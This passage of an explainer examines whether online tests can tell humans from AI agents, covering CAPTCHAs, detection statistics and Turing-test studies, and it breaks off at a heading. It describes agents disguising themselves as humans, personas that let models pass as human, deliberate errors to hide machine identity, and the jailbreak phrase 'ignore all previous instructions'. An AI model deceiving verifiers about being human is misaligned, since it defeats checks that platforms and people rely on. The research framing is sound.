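# Can a Reliable Test Tell Humans from AI Agents Online?

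## What a human-machine test has to decide

A human-machine test is any procedure an online service uses to decide whether a person or a program is producing the behaviour it sees. The party that runs the test, usually a website or platform, is the verifier. Some tests are visible, like the picture puzzle in front of a sign-up form, while others run in the background, unnoticed by most visitors. Email providers use these tests to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk, and survey firms use them because they want to pay only for people's opinions. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large part of the web, serves 7.6 billion such challenges a day.

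For most of the web's history, the programs that visited websites were scripted bots, which follow steps their author fixed in advance. Agents are a newer kind of program, in which a language model reads the page and chooses the next click or keystroke.

### Turing's game and its reversal

The idea of telling people from machines by their behaviour goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with a party game in which an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. The answers are typed so that the players' voices don't reveal who they are. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the best-known version today, the judge questions a machine and a person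 and has to identify the machine. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing also saw that a good imitator has to hide its strengths. He said a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, in reply to the objection that an interrogator could identify it by its perfect accuracy. One of his sample exchanges shows how that might look. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about thirty seconds the answer comes back as 105621. This is 100 too low, though Turing does not point out the error.

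Online tests reverse the game, with software as the judge and visitors having to prove they are human. The best-known example is the CAPTCHA, an automatically generated and graded puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. According to lecture notes from Rutgers University, the first known use of the idea was by the search engine AltaVista in 1997. Many people call this a "reverse Turing test", but *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically* (von Ahn, Blum and Langford, 2004) avoids the name because others had already used it for a game in which both players pretend to be a computer.

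The purpose of the test changed along with the judge. Turing wanted a workable substitute for the question of whether machines can think, but a website uses a test to protect something from programs, whether or not they can think. Von Ahn and colleagues give the example of a poll that the site Slashdot ran in November 1999 to find the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT answered the next day with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000.

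The verifier's position is in some ways worse than that of the interrogator in Turing's test. The interrogator knows that exactly one of the two players is a machine, so even a random guess is right half the time. The interrogator also has several minutes to ask anything. A verifier sees one visitor at a time, often for a few seconds, and does not know what share of visitors are machines. Mistakes are also more serious than in Turing's game, because a person whom a sign-up form mistakes for a machine is denied an account.

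### How an agent uses a website

A language model takes in text and images but puts out only text, so it needs other software to capture the page and move the mouse. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes how this works. A program gives the model a task, such as saving a picture of a cat, and a list of actions it may request. The model looks at a screenshot and replies with a request, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a new screenshot. The program performs the click, takes the screenshot and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action.

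Some agents work from the text of the page instead. In one example from OpenAI's developer guide, the model receives the text of a visitor-badge form and a list of its two controls, a name box and a button. It outputs instructions to enter the name "Mira" in the box and then click the button. Playwright, a common library for controlling a browser from a program, does the typing and clicking. People who write scripted bots also use Playwright.

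OpenAI recommends having its model GPT-6 Astra write code that can carry out several actions in one run, using loops and conditions. While the code runs, the agent is hard to distinguish from a scripted bot, except that a model wrote the script moments earlier and will look at the result before writing the next one.

The website receives clicks, keystrokes and page requests but cannot observe this cycle, so the verifier has to infer from these signals what produced them.

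### Five kinds of visitor

Once agents are in the picture, "human or machine?" covers at least five situations.

| Visitor | Example | Does a one-word verdict describe the visit? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Someone fills in a survey by hand | Yes, "human" |
| A scripted bot | A program submits the same form a thousand times | Yes, "machine" |
| An agent acting alone | A model fills in paid surveys all day, and nobody follows the individual visits | Yes, "machine" |
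| An agent sent by a person | An assistant books the concert ticket that its user asked for | In part: a machine clicks, but a person wants the ticket |
| A person helped by AI | Someone clicks through a survey and pastes in answers that a chatbot wrote | In part: a person clicks, but a model supplied the words |

Someone started each of these programs, so "alone" is a matter of degree. Here it means that no one asked for the particular visit.

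When a person sends an agent to a website, "machine" is the correct verdict on who is clicking, but it may not help the verifier. Cloudflare argues in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that an assistant booking concert tickets is not meaningfully different from the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand, and that websites want some bots and would rather keep some humans out. On this view, a site owner needs to know whether the visitor is attacking the site, overloading it or cheating its advertisers.

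A shop that turned away every machine would probably be turning away customers. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) cites an analysis by the web-analytics service Microsoft Clarity in which 25% of agents' sessions reached a checkout and 20% submitted a form.

The argument applies less well to other verifiers. A survey firm pays for people's opinions, so an answer composed by an agent is worthless to it, no matter how politely the agent behaved or who sent the agent. The Slashdot poll similarly needed one vote from each person who held an opinion. Verifiers also differ in whether they care that a person had help from AI. A ticket seller has no reason to care that a chatbot suggested the seats, but a survey firm doesn't get the opinion it paid for if a chatbot supplied the answer, even though a test that watches the clicks would correctly report a human. An accurate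 verdict can therefore leave the verifier's question unanswered, and how often that happens depends on what the service is for.

### Errors, thresholds and AUC

Many tests produce a score before they reach a verdict. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3*, which shows the visitor no puzzle, returns a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0. Google describes 1.0 as "very likely a good interaction", which is not quite the same as a human one. The website chooses a threshold and treats visitors who score below it as machines. Google advises starting at 0.5 and adjusting to the site's own traffic and tolerance for risk.

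A test can wrongly pass a machine as human, which is a false acceptance, or wrongly treat a person as a machine, which is a false rejection. If the test passes everyone who scores above a threshold, raising the threshold can reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two machines score 0.6 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 passes all three people but also the machine that scored 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 rejects both machines but also the person who scored 0.4. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because one machine scored higher than one person.

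AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate humans from machines without using a threshold. It is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen human as more human than a randomly chosen machine, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the small example, the human has the higher score in five of the six possible human-machine pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

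*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents on the same short psychological tasks. On the tasks where agents did about as well as people, a classifier that saw only the results reached an average AUC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. A classifier that saw how the participants did the tasks reached 0.88.

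An AUC of 0.88 may not be reliable enough for a verifier, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no website could accept. If the scores of people and machines follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects only 2% of people catches about 35% of machines at this AUC. Catching 90% of machines while still rejecting only 2% of people requires an AUC of about 0.99. These numbers are only a rough guide, since real scores may not follow bell curves and a verifier can combine several tasks.

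### Why the share of agents matters

AUC also doesn't reflect how common machines are, which can matter more than the quality of the test. If 500 of 10,000 sign-ups come from agents and 9,500 from people, a test that flags 90% of agents and 2% of people will flag 450 agents and 190 people. About 70% of the 640 flagged sign-ups will be from agents.

If only 50 of the 10,000 sign-ups come from agents, the same test flags 45 agents and 199 people. Only 18% of those flagged are agents, and a website that refused every flagged sign-up would turn away more than four people for each agent it stopped.

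In general, if *b* is the share of agents among visitors, *t* the share of agents that the test flags and *f* the share of people that it flags, then

share of flagged visitors who are agents = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is even smaller. With 50 agents among 10,000 sign-ups, a verifier who wanted nine in ten flagged sign-ups to be agents could flag at most 5 of the 9,950 people, a false rejection rate of about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 50 in the example.

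Low shares like this are realistic. Over thirty days, Packer found that 0.2% of the 9.8 million visitors to sites using his detection service were agents browsing for a person. Bots made up 44%, and excluding them raises the agents' share to 0.35%, or about 1 in 300. At that rate, the test in the example would be correct for roughly 14% of the visitors it flagged.

The figure needs careful interpretation. Packer sells agent detection, though a low count hardly helps him sell it. His customers are mostly sites that already suspected a bot problem, and the total omits any agents his service failed to recognise. The figure also counts visitors, not sign-ups. Agents visit sites to complete tasks, so they may well make up a larger share of sign-ups than of visitors, and a firm that pays for completed surveys should expect more of them than a newspaper does.

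Even the share of ordinary bots depends on whether one counts visitors or requests. Packer puts it at 44% of visitors, while IBM's *The web's top user?* reports a Cloudflare figure of 57.6% of all requests. Packer's service also counts only browsers that run a page's code, which many simple bots never do. A verifier has to estimate the share in its own traffic.

The effect of a flag also depends on what the site does next. Google suggests using the threshold to decide who goes straight through and who faces a further check. The 199 people in the example lose some time if the flag leads only to a second test, but they lose the account if it leads to refusal. They may not be a random 2% of the public. Cloudflare names screen-reader users and employees behind a company's proxy among the people whose traffic no longer matches what was once expected of a human visitor.

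### Where the evidence comes from

A verifier can judge whether a visitor is human from what the visitor says or writes, whether the visitor solves a puzzle, or how the visitor carries out a task, regardless of the result. It can also examine the software at the other end of the connection. Or, instead of inspecting the visit, it can accept a token from an organization that has already checked that the visitor is a person. Every method except the token works only to the extent that people and machines behave differently, and an agent's developer can try to reduce that difference.

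## When two sources of behaviour can be told apart at all

A test of behaviour can work only if people and machines leave different records. Statisticians measure the difference with the total variation distance (TV), which determines the lowest error rate any test can reach, whatever software it uses. Two research groups applied this measure to AI-written text in 2023 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One argued that detection becomes unreliable as models improve, while the other argued that it is nearly always possible with enough samples. Their mathematics holds for any two sources, so it covers records of clicks and pauses as well as text.

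### Total variation distance

Suppose a website notes how long each visitor waits before the first click, and that people and agents differ like this:

| Wait before first click | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Long | 20% | 40% |

TV is the largest difference in probability that two sources give to any one event. In the example it is 0.2, because people are 20 percentage points more likely than agents to make a short wait, and no other outcome or combination of outcomes shows a larger gap. If *h*(*x*) is the probability that a person produces the record *x*, and *m*(*x*) the probability that a machine does, then

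TV = ½ Σ |*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible records. A TV of 0 means that the two sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means that they never produce the same record.

If half the visitors are people, the best test assigns each record to the source that produces it more often. It answers "human" after a short wait and "machine" after a long one, and after a medium wait it can pick either. Its mistakes come from the less likely source, so each record adds half of the smaller of its two probabilities to the error rate. In the example that makes ½ (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. In general,

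lowest possible error rate = ½ Σ min(*h*(*x*), *m*(*x*)) = (1 − TV)/2.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives this formula for essays and points out that the limit comes from the evidence. A better classifier can get closer to the limit, but only better evidence can lower it. An error rate of zero requires a TV of 1, which means that no record a person might leave could also come from a machine.

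The formula assumes that a visitor is equally likely to be an agent or a person, which is rarely true for verifiers. If 1 visitor in 300 is an agent, a test that passes everyone is wrong only 0.3% of the time, but it is useless because it catches no agents. The definition of TV gives a limit that holds at any odds. Because "the test flags this visitor" is an event, the share of agents flagged can exceed the share of people flagged by at most TV. A test that flags 90% of agents and 2% of people, like the one in the sign-up example, can exist only where TV is at least 0.88.

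### The ceiling on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUC. AUC gets its name from a curve that plots the share of machines flagged against the share of people flagged at every threshold. For a test that guesses, the curve is a diagonal line. A real test's curve can rise at most TV above the diagonal and can never go above 1, and the area under that boundary gives

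AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best test in the waiting-time example reaches only 0.63, so this maximum is not always achievable, although Sadasivan and colleagues construct cases in which a test does achieve it.

The inequality also gives a minimum for TV. For example, the average AUC of 0.88 in Rmus and colleagues' study is possible only if TV is at least 0.51. A low AUC does not show that TV is small, because the classifier may be poor, as Garland notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026). Nor does the failure of human judges to tell the sources apart. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues put undisclosed AI teammates into online groups. The 786 participants did no better than chance at identifying them, but software that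 analysed the conversations could identify them very accurately.

### The reply from many samples

A verifier with only one sample can do little with a TV of 0.2, but many verifiers have more samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account with many posts. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples a test may need grows as 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample value, so halving it can quadruple the number needed.

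In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. That is a larger gain than the theory predicts, since two independent bell-curve scores with an AUC of 0.73 each combine to an AUC of only about 0.81. Something other than the second text probably helped, perhaps the way the experimenters rebuilt their training data into pairs.

The effect of sample size is easier to see with a single feature, such as the time between clicks. Suppose that people and machines both follow bell curves of equal width and that their averages differ by Cohen's *d* of 0.4, meaning 0.4 standard deviations. Then

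AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. One observation gives an AUC of Φ(0.28), or 0.61. Averaging *n* independent observations shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √*n*, so *d* grows by the same factor. With 25 observations *d* becomes 0.4 × 5 = 2, and AUC rises to 0.92.

Even then, a threshold that rejects 2% of people would catch only about 48% of machines. Catching 90% while still rejecting 2% of people takes about 70 independent observations. If the verifier can reject no more than 1 person in 2,000, as in the example with few agents, catching 90% takes about 131.

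### Why one long session adds less

The observations from a single session are not independent. A person who clicks slowly once tends to click slowly throughout, so each new click partly repeats what the earlier ones showed. If any two observations from the same visitor have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them carry as much information about the average as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 clicks are worth about 4.3.

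| Observations | AUC if independent | AUC if correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.73 |

If the correlation between clicks is ρ = 0.2, a session of any length gives no more information than 1/ρ = 5 independent clicks, so AUC cannot exceed 0.74. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real correlation will depend on the feature.

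Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that detection is still possible with dependent samples for any TV above zero, though it takes more samples. Their theorem assumes that the record divides into groups that are independent of one another, such as the paragraphs on different topics in a long document. A visit to a sign-up form may well be a single group. Sadasivan and colleagues similarly object that sentences in a document are correlated, and that a teacher cannot ask a student for several essays just to get more samples.

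A verifier can partly overcome this by measuring different things. Twenty-five features with little connection between them give much more information than 25 repeats of one. Separate sessions also help, but only if the verifier knows that the same source produced them, and an operator can open a new account for each. Looking for groups of accounts that behave alike also has a limit. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes it for people who copy an AI model by querying it from many accounts. Ordinary users act in groups too, for example when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, so a monitor can catch a copying campaign only if it stands out more than the most unusual innocent group.

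Each sample is also less informative when a machine's output contains human material. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a bound for longer texts. Under that bound, if half of the output is human-like, the effective total variation distance (TV) is halved and a test needs about four times as much text.

On the other hand, correlation can be evidence. Suppose an agent picks each pause at random from a large pool of human pauses. For any single pause, its TV from people is zero, so the many-samples theorem seems not to help. But each of its sessions mixes pauses from quick and slow people, while a real person's pauses resemble one another. An imitator therefore has to match whole sessions, which is harder than matching each action separately.

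### People are not one source

So far *h*(*x*) has described people as if they all behaved alike. But a verifier tests individuals whose habits are unknown, and some may behave much more like a machine than the average person does.

Garland works out the consequences for student essays. Suppose 10% of students write in a way that is within a total variation distance of 0.05 from AI output. A detector that flags 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' essays, because the two rates can differ by at most 0.05. In a university of 10,000, that means at least 750 students are falsely accused, or 7.5% of the total, even if the detector makes no mistakes about anyone else. If the university instead caps each student's risk of a false accusation at 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

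Garland chose the 10% and the 0.05 for illustration, and nobody has measured either directly. The reasoning also applies to clicks or typing, and it holds even if AI models never improve. However, it assumes that the detector judges a single piece of work with no information about its author. A verifier with a record of a customer's normal behaviour can compare the customer with that record instead of with people in general.

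### The impossibility argument

The arguments against reliable detection combine into a single argument with four premises. An "adversary" in this argument is anyone who wants a machine to pass as human.

1. The verifier sees only a finite record sent over a network.
2. A machine can approximate any distribution of records that people produce.
3. An adversary can obtain the data and computing power to do it.
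4. The verifier cannot stay ahead by changing the test.

If all four are true, an adversary can bring TV close to zero and keep it there, and no test will do much better than guessing. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) reaches this conclusion for text, treating detection as possible only until models write sufficiently like people.

### What the verifier can observe

The first premise is hard to dispute for tests that rely on behaviour alone. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, observes that digital communication is a stream of 0s and 1s, so a person and a machine that send the same stream look the same. This is also true when the person is copying out a machine's answer. Winchell proposes measuring the time or energy used to produce the answer.

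A website can easily measure how long a visitor takes to answer. In one of Winchell's examples, the visitor has under five seconds to find the pixel of a particular colour in a large image, presented as a grid of values, which a program can do but a person cannot. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a proposal for admitting agents and keeping people out, sets a time limit far longer than an AI needs and far shorter than a person needs. In both tests, a fast answer shows that a machine took part, but a slow one could come from either a person or a program, since a program can wait.

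For the opposite purpose, a verifier needs a speed that people can reach and agents cannot. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in *Turing Test on Screen*, which recorded people and agents using phone apps. People mostly went from one action to the next almost at once. One agent typically took 5 to 10 seconds between actions, and a second agent took 50 to 80 seconds, because the model had to process the screen each time. However, some of these agents ran models from 2024, and the gap shrinks as models get faster. An agent that writes code for several actions at once doesn't pause between them.

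Energy use is harder to measure. Winchell imagines an imitation game in which the interrogator also sees how much energy each answer took, but concedes that the necessary meter does not exist and would be impractical at scale. Even if someone built one, the reading would have to reach the website over the network from equipment the visitor controls, and a machine could send a false number as easily as a false answer. The website could trust the reading only if it came from tamper-proof hardware, and it would then be relying more on the hardware's maker than on the visitor's behaviour.

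A test can also make visitors spend a resource without identifying them. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), which proposes a check that a language model is taking part in an exchange, compares model inference to human attention. Both take substantial resources to supply, whereas a script can repeat a request using almost none. Such a check limits the number of low-effort requests a site receives, which may be all its owner wants, but it cannot show that a visitor is a person.

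The first premise fails when the verifier asks for something other than behaviour. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a study of groups of web agents that explore a site together, states the limit in terms of TV and says that when the distributions match, a defender can demand new evidence (such as stronger authorization), disclose less to every visitor, or accept some leakage. A token certifying that a visitor is a person is new evidence in this sense, so the impossibility argument does not apply to it.

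### Whether a machine can match human records

The second premise is true in principle. There are finitely many records of a given length, so a program could store them all in a large enough table and produce each as often as people do. For an interactive test, the table would contain the possible replies to every exchange so far. No one could build such a table, so this is a weak argument about real machines.

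Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a stronger result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This training can produce a model whose output no test of limited size can reliably distinguish from the training text by examining *k* consecutive tokens at a time. The proof relies on the fact that any test that separates the two kinds of text can also be used to improve the model, by making the passages the test picks out less likely. Once training has reduced the prediction error so far that a slightly larger model would barely reduce it further, no such test can exist.

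The size of the model in the theorem grows moderately with *k* and with the size of the test, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially in *k*. The theorem therefore does not show that indistinguishable output is practical to compute over long stretches. It also concerns a particular kind of neural network and compares the model with its training text, not with the people who use a website. It does not cover the further training that developers usually do to make a model a useful assistant.

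Cao and Vempala also describe text that language models cannot imitate. A person can write "the prime factors of this number are ..." about a huge number by first picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that receives the number first has to factor it, and beyond a certain size it will fail. A verifier cannot use this difference, because people cannot factor huge numbers on request either. It needs a task that people can do and machines cannot, which is the idea behind the CAPTCHA.

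Sadasivan and colleagues looked for direct evidence that better models write more like people. They estimated the TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the calculation possible, they sorted all tokens into five groups. Because this sorting can only hide differences, the true TV may be much larger than the estimates and may not have fallen as they did.

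The claim that TV becomes small also faces a technical objection. A language model chooses among likely words using a pseudorandom number generator, which computes its whole sequence from a short starting value, or seed. The model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the texts a person might write, so its TV from people is, strictly speaking, close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no practical test can exploit this if the seed is secret. They define a second version of TV that counts only the differences a computer can find in a reasonable time, and show that nearly the same ceiling on AUC applies. This second version is the relevant one for a website with a few seconds to decide.

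### What imitation costs

Even if a machine can match people in principle, an adversary may lack the means to build it. Earlier theory guarantees that a program shown enough examples from a formal language, a set of strings that follow fixed rules, can eventually produce new valid strings. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, found that the number of examples needed can be infeasibly large even for very simple languages. These are worst cases, and human browsing may be easier to learn. But the result shows that the third premise does not follow from the second.

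Data on human behaviour is fairly easy to get. Zhu and colleagues have published their recordings of people using touchscreens, and anyone who runs a website can record its visitors. The verifier may still have more data, since a company such as Cloudflare observes far more sessions than most adversaries could collect. Such a company also knows which features it measures.

An adversary also does not need a TV of zero. At a TV of 0.2, a verifier that rejects 2% of people can catch at most 22% of machines. Someone who opens accounts in bulk may accept losing about one in five and have no reason to improve the imitation, but a 22% risk may be too high for someone who needs one particular account. The third premise is therefore more plausible for some adversaries than others, and it becomes more plausible as models and computing get cheaper.

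### Changing the test

A verifier that can choose its questions is better off than one that receives a finished record. Schnell describes the choice as a search for the questioning strategy that maximises TV. With the best strategy, the lowest error rate is (1 − TV)/2. Letting each question depend on previous answers cannot make the best strategy worse, because the verifier can ignore those answers. An imitator has to match people on every question the verifier might ask.

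Fixed detectors do badly against imitators that change. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) notes that detectors of political bot campaigns learn from fixed data and are useful when future campaigns look like past ones. The paper instead models the contest as a game in which the bot chooses the emotion, type and timing of its posts, and the detector decides whether to wait, flag the account or pass it. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) found that detectors trained on older imitation software did no better than chance against newer imitators, but that retraining on the new output restored some of their ability to tell imitators from humans.

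Neither side has a permanent advantage in such a contest. The adversary learns from each attempt, because a refusal shows that the imitation was not good enough. Cao and Vempala's proof, which uses any working test to improve the model, suggests how valuable this feedback can be. A verifier can respond by delaying or hiding its verdicts, or by keeping several tests in reserve, but each new test is also unfamiliar to the people who have to pass it.

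The fourth premise is therefore the least secure. The impossibility argument is correct that tests of behaviour must fail if a machine matches people on every test a website could give, but it does not show that machines have reached that point or when they will. Short of that point, a verifier can keep finding differences as long as it adapts faster than the adversary.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

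A test's reliability depends on what its opponents know and how hard they try to evade it. The easiest opponents are today's agents as their developers ship them, with no attempt at disguise. Zhu and colleagues found that two standard classifiers identified unmodified phone agents with accuracies of around 0.98 and 0.995. On an even mix of people and agents, an accuracy of 0.98 implies a TV of at least 0.96. The agents swiped in straight lines and their taps lasted almost no time, both side effects of how the software sends touches to the phone. A test that reliably detects undisguised agents can be very useful, because someone who sends an assistant to buy a ticket often has no reason to disguise it. The result does not show how well the test would work once people have a reason to disguise their agents.

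A harder case is an adversary who wants to pass the test but does not know what it measures. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which identifies web agents by a combination of behaviour, timing and technical traits, assumes this kind of adversary, who may give a false browser name. Such an adversary is likely to disguise some traits and overlook others, and the mismatch is itself evidence. The paper argues that a better-informed adversary would need considerable resources for full imitation, but leaves testing this to future work. The test is reliable in this sense only while what it measures stays secret, and an adversary who can make many attempts may be able to work out what that is.

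The hardest adversary to detect knows the test and trains against it. The test's success then depends on the smallest TV the adversary can reach with worthwhile effort, rather than the TV between people and current agents. Zhu and colleagues write this as a game in which the detector tries to maximize the difference between people and agents, while the agent tries to minimize it and still complete its task. The impossibility argument is about this adversary, so a high score against unmodified agents does not refute it.

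The verifier has some protection even here, because the agent must still complete its task. If imitating people means working at human speed, an agent that once submitted a thousand forms an hour can submit only as many as a person could. Its operator can compensate by running more agents at once, but each one needs its own account and connection, and the verifier can make those harder to obtain.

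## What conversation and written text reveal

The judge in Turing's game sees only typed words. On many online services, a moderator reading a post or a researcher reading a survey answer is still in the same position. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how well people and software can tell whether a machine wrote such text, and people usually do worse than the best software.

### Five-minute conversations

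In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. They registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The first results circulated in 2025, and the published version of May 2026 adds a longer test.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight games, four as judge and four as the human witness. A game lasted up to five minutes, and messages could have at most 300 characters. The program's replies arrived after a delay that depended on the length of the messages. In the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed, the median conversation had only eight messages.

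Four programs played the machine: GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules. The three language models received a prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked each program as the human.

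| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In two-party tests from 2024, where the judge talks to a single witness, GPT-4 passed as human 49.7% of the time in one study and 54% in another. The three-party game is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person.

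A rate near 50%, like LLaMa's with the persona, means that the judges could not tell the program from a person. GPT-4.5's rate was 73%, so reversing every verdict in those games would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations with GPT-4.5 therefore did differ from those with people, and the judges responded to the difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that a judge compares each witness with a mental picture of how people and AI systems behave, and a program can fit the human picture better than a real person does.

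The persona made most of the difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. This limitation is of little help to a verifier, because anyone who deploys a model can write the persona for it.

### Which questions helped

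Most judges made conversation. In 61% of games they asked about everyday matters such as the witness's job or day, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions that Turing imagined.

Judges were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions (for example, "ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about experiences such as falling in love, so they can easily answer questions about them.

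When judges explained their verdicts afterwards, they most often mentioned writing style, but their verdicts were more accurate when they considered how directly a witness answered or noticed that a witness didn't know something. Although Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, ignorance is still good evidence of a person unless a prompt tells the model to plead ignorance, as some prompts now do.

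### Objections to the design

A program would also score 50% if the judges guessed at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Judges identified the person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they were not guessing.

Some judges said they chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. This may explain at least part of ELIZA's 23%, which might otherwise suggest that some judges were gullible.

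Critics can also object that the persona is a trick, since slang and lower-case typing only disguise the machine. Jones and Bergen answer that the program has to beat a real person in each game, so avoiding obvious mistakes is not enough. They concede that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. That matters for claims about what the models can do, but it matters less to a verifier, because the people it checks have not been coached.

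Five minutes may be too short a test, so Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment with 205 Prolific workers, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes and the median conversation had 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. When the two language models used the same persona, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA.

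The extra time may have helped a little. LLaMa's rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but judges in the five-minute games also did better against LLaMa the longer they talked. A similar comparison isn't possible for OpenAI's models because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5. No one in these experiments talked for an hour or returned to the same witness over several days, as the target of a romance scam might.

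The judges also had no training, received no feedback after a round and got no reward for being right. Jones and Bergen leave open whether expertise, practice or payment would help. Their results therefore show only that untrained people cannot pick out a well-prompted model in a few minutes of chat.

### Are some readers better?

Evidence on individual skill at telling humans from AI is limited. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy.

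*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo et al., 2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one generated by a model. Readers picked the real one 61% of the time. The figure was 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against the smaller Llama 3 70B. Fifty-eight readers were right at least 80% of the time, but this is little evidence that they were more skilled than the rest. Each reader judged only about six pairs, and if all of them had the same 61% chance of being right, about 50 would reach 80% by luck.

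People do better in some settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and models took part in group discussions and then judged one another. People were right 72% of the time and models 47%. The models wrote much longer messages than the people, which probably made them easier to identify. Jones and Bergen's 300-character limit removed much of that clue.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated two reasons why a reader might fail to tell human text from AI text. The text may contain no evidence of its source, or the reader may not use the evidence. People and models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 judges then compared answers in pairs, one from a person and one from a model, and had to find either the human's or the AI's.

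A simple statistical model compared the human and AI answers in each pair on twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It identified which was which in 98% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5, so GPT-5 wrote more like people than GPT-4 did, but its answers were still usually identifiable. Human judges did much worse. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is guessing, they scored 1.10 at finding the human answer when the other came from GPT-4 and only 0.27 when it came from GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it judged the same kind of pair.

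The best clues had also changed. Length helped identify GPT-4 but was much less useful against GPT-5, where dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors mattered more. Human judges relied only weakly on those two clues. Frequent chatbot users were better than other judges at identifying GPT-5's answer when asked to find the AI, but no better when asked to find the human. Practice may therefore help somewhat, but what readers learn about one model may not apply to the next.

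### How software scores a text

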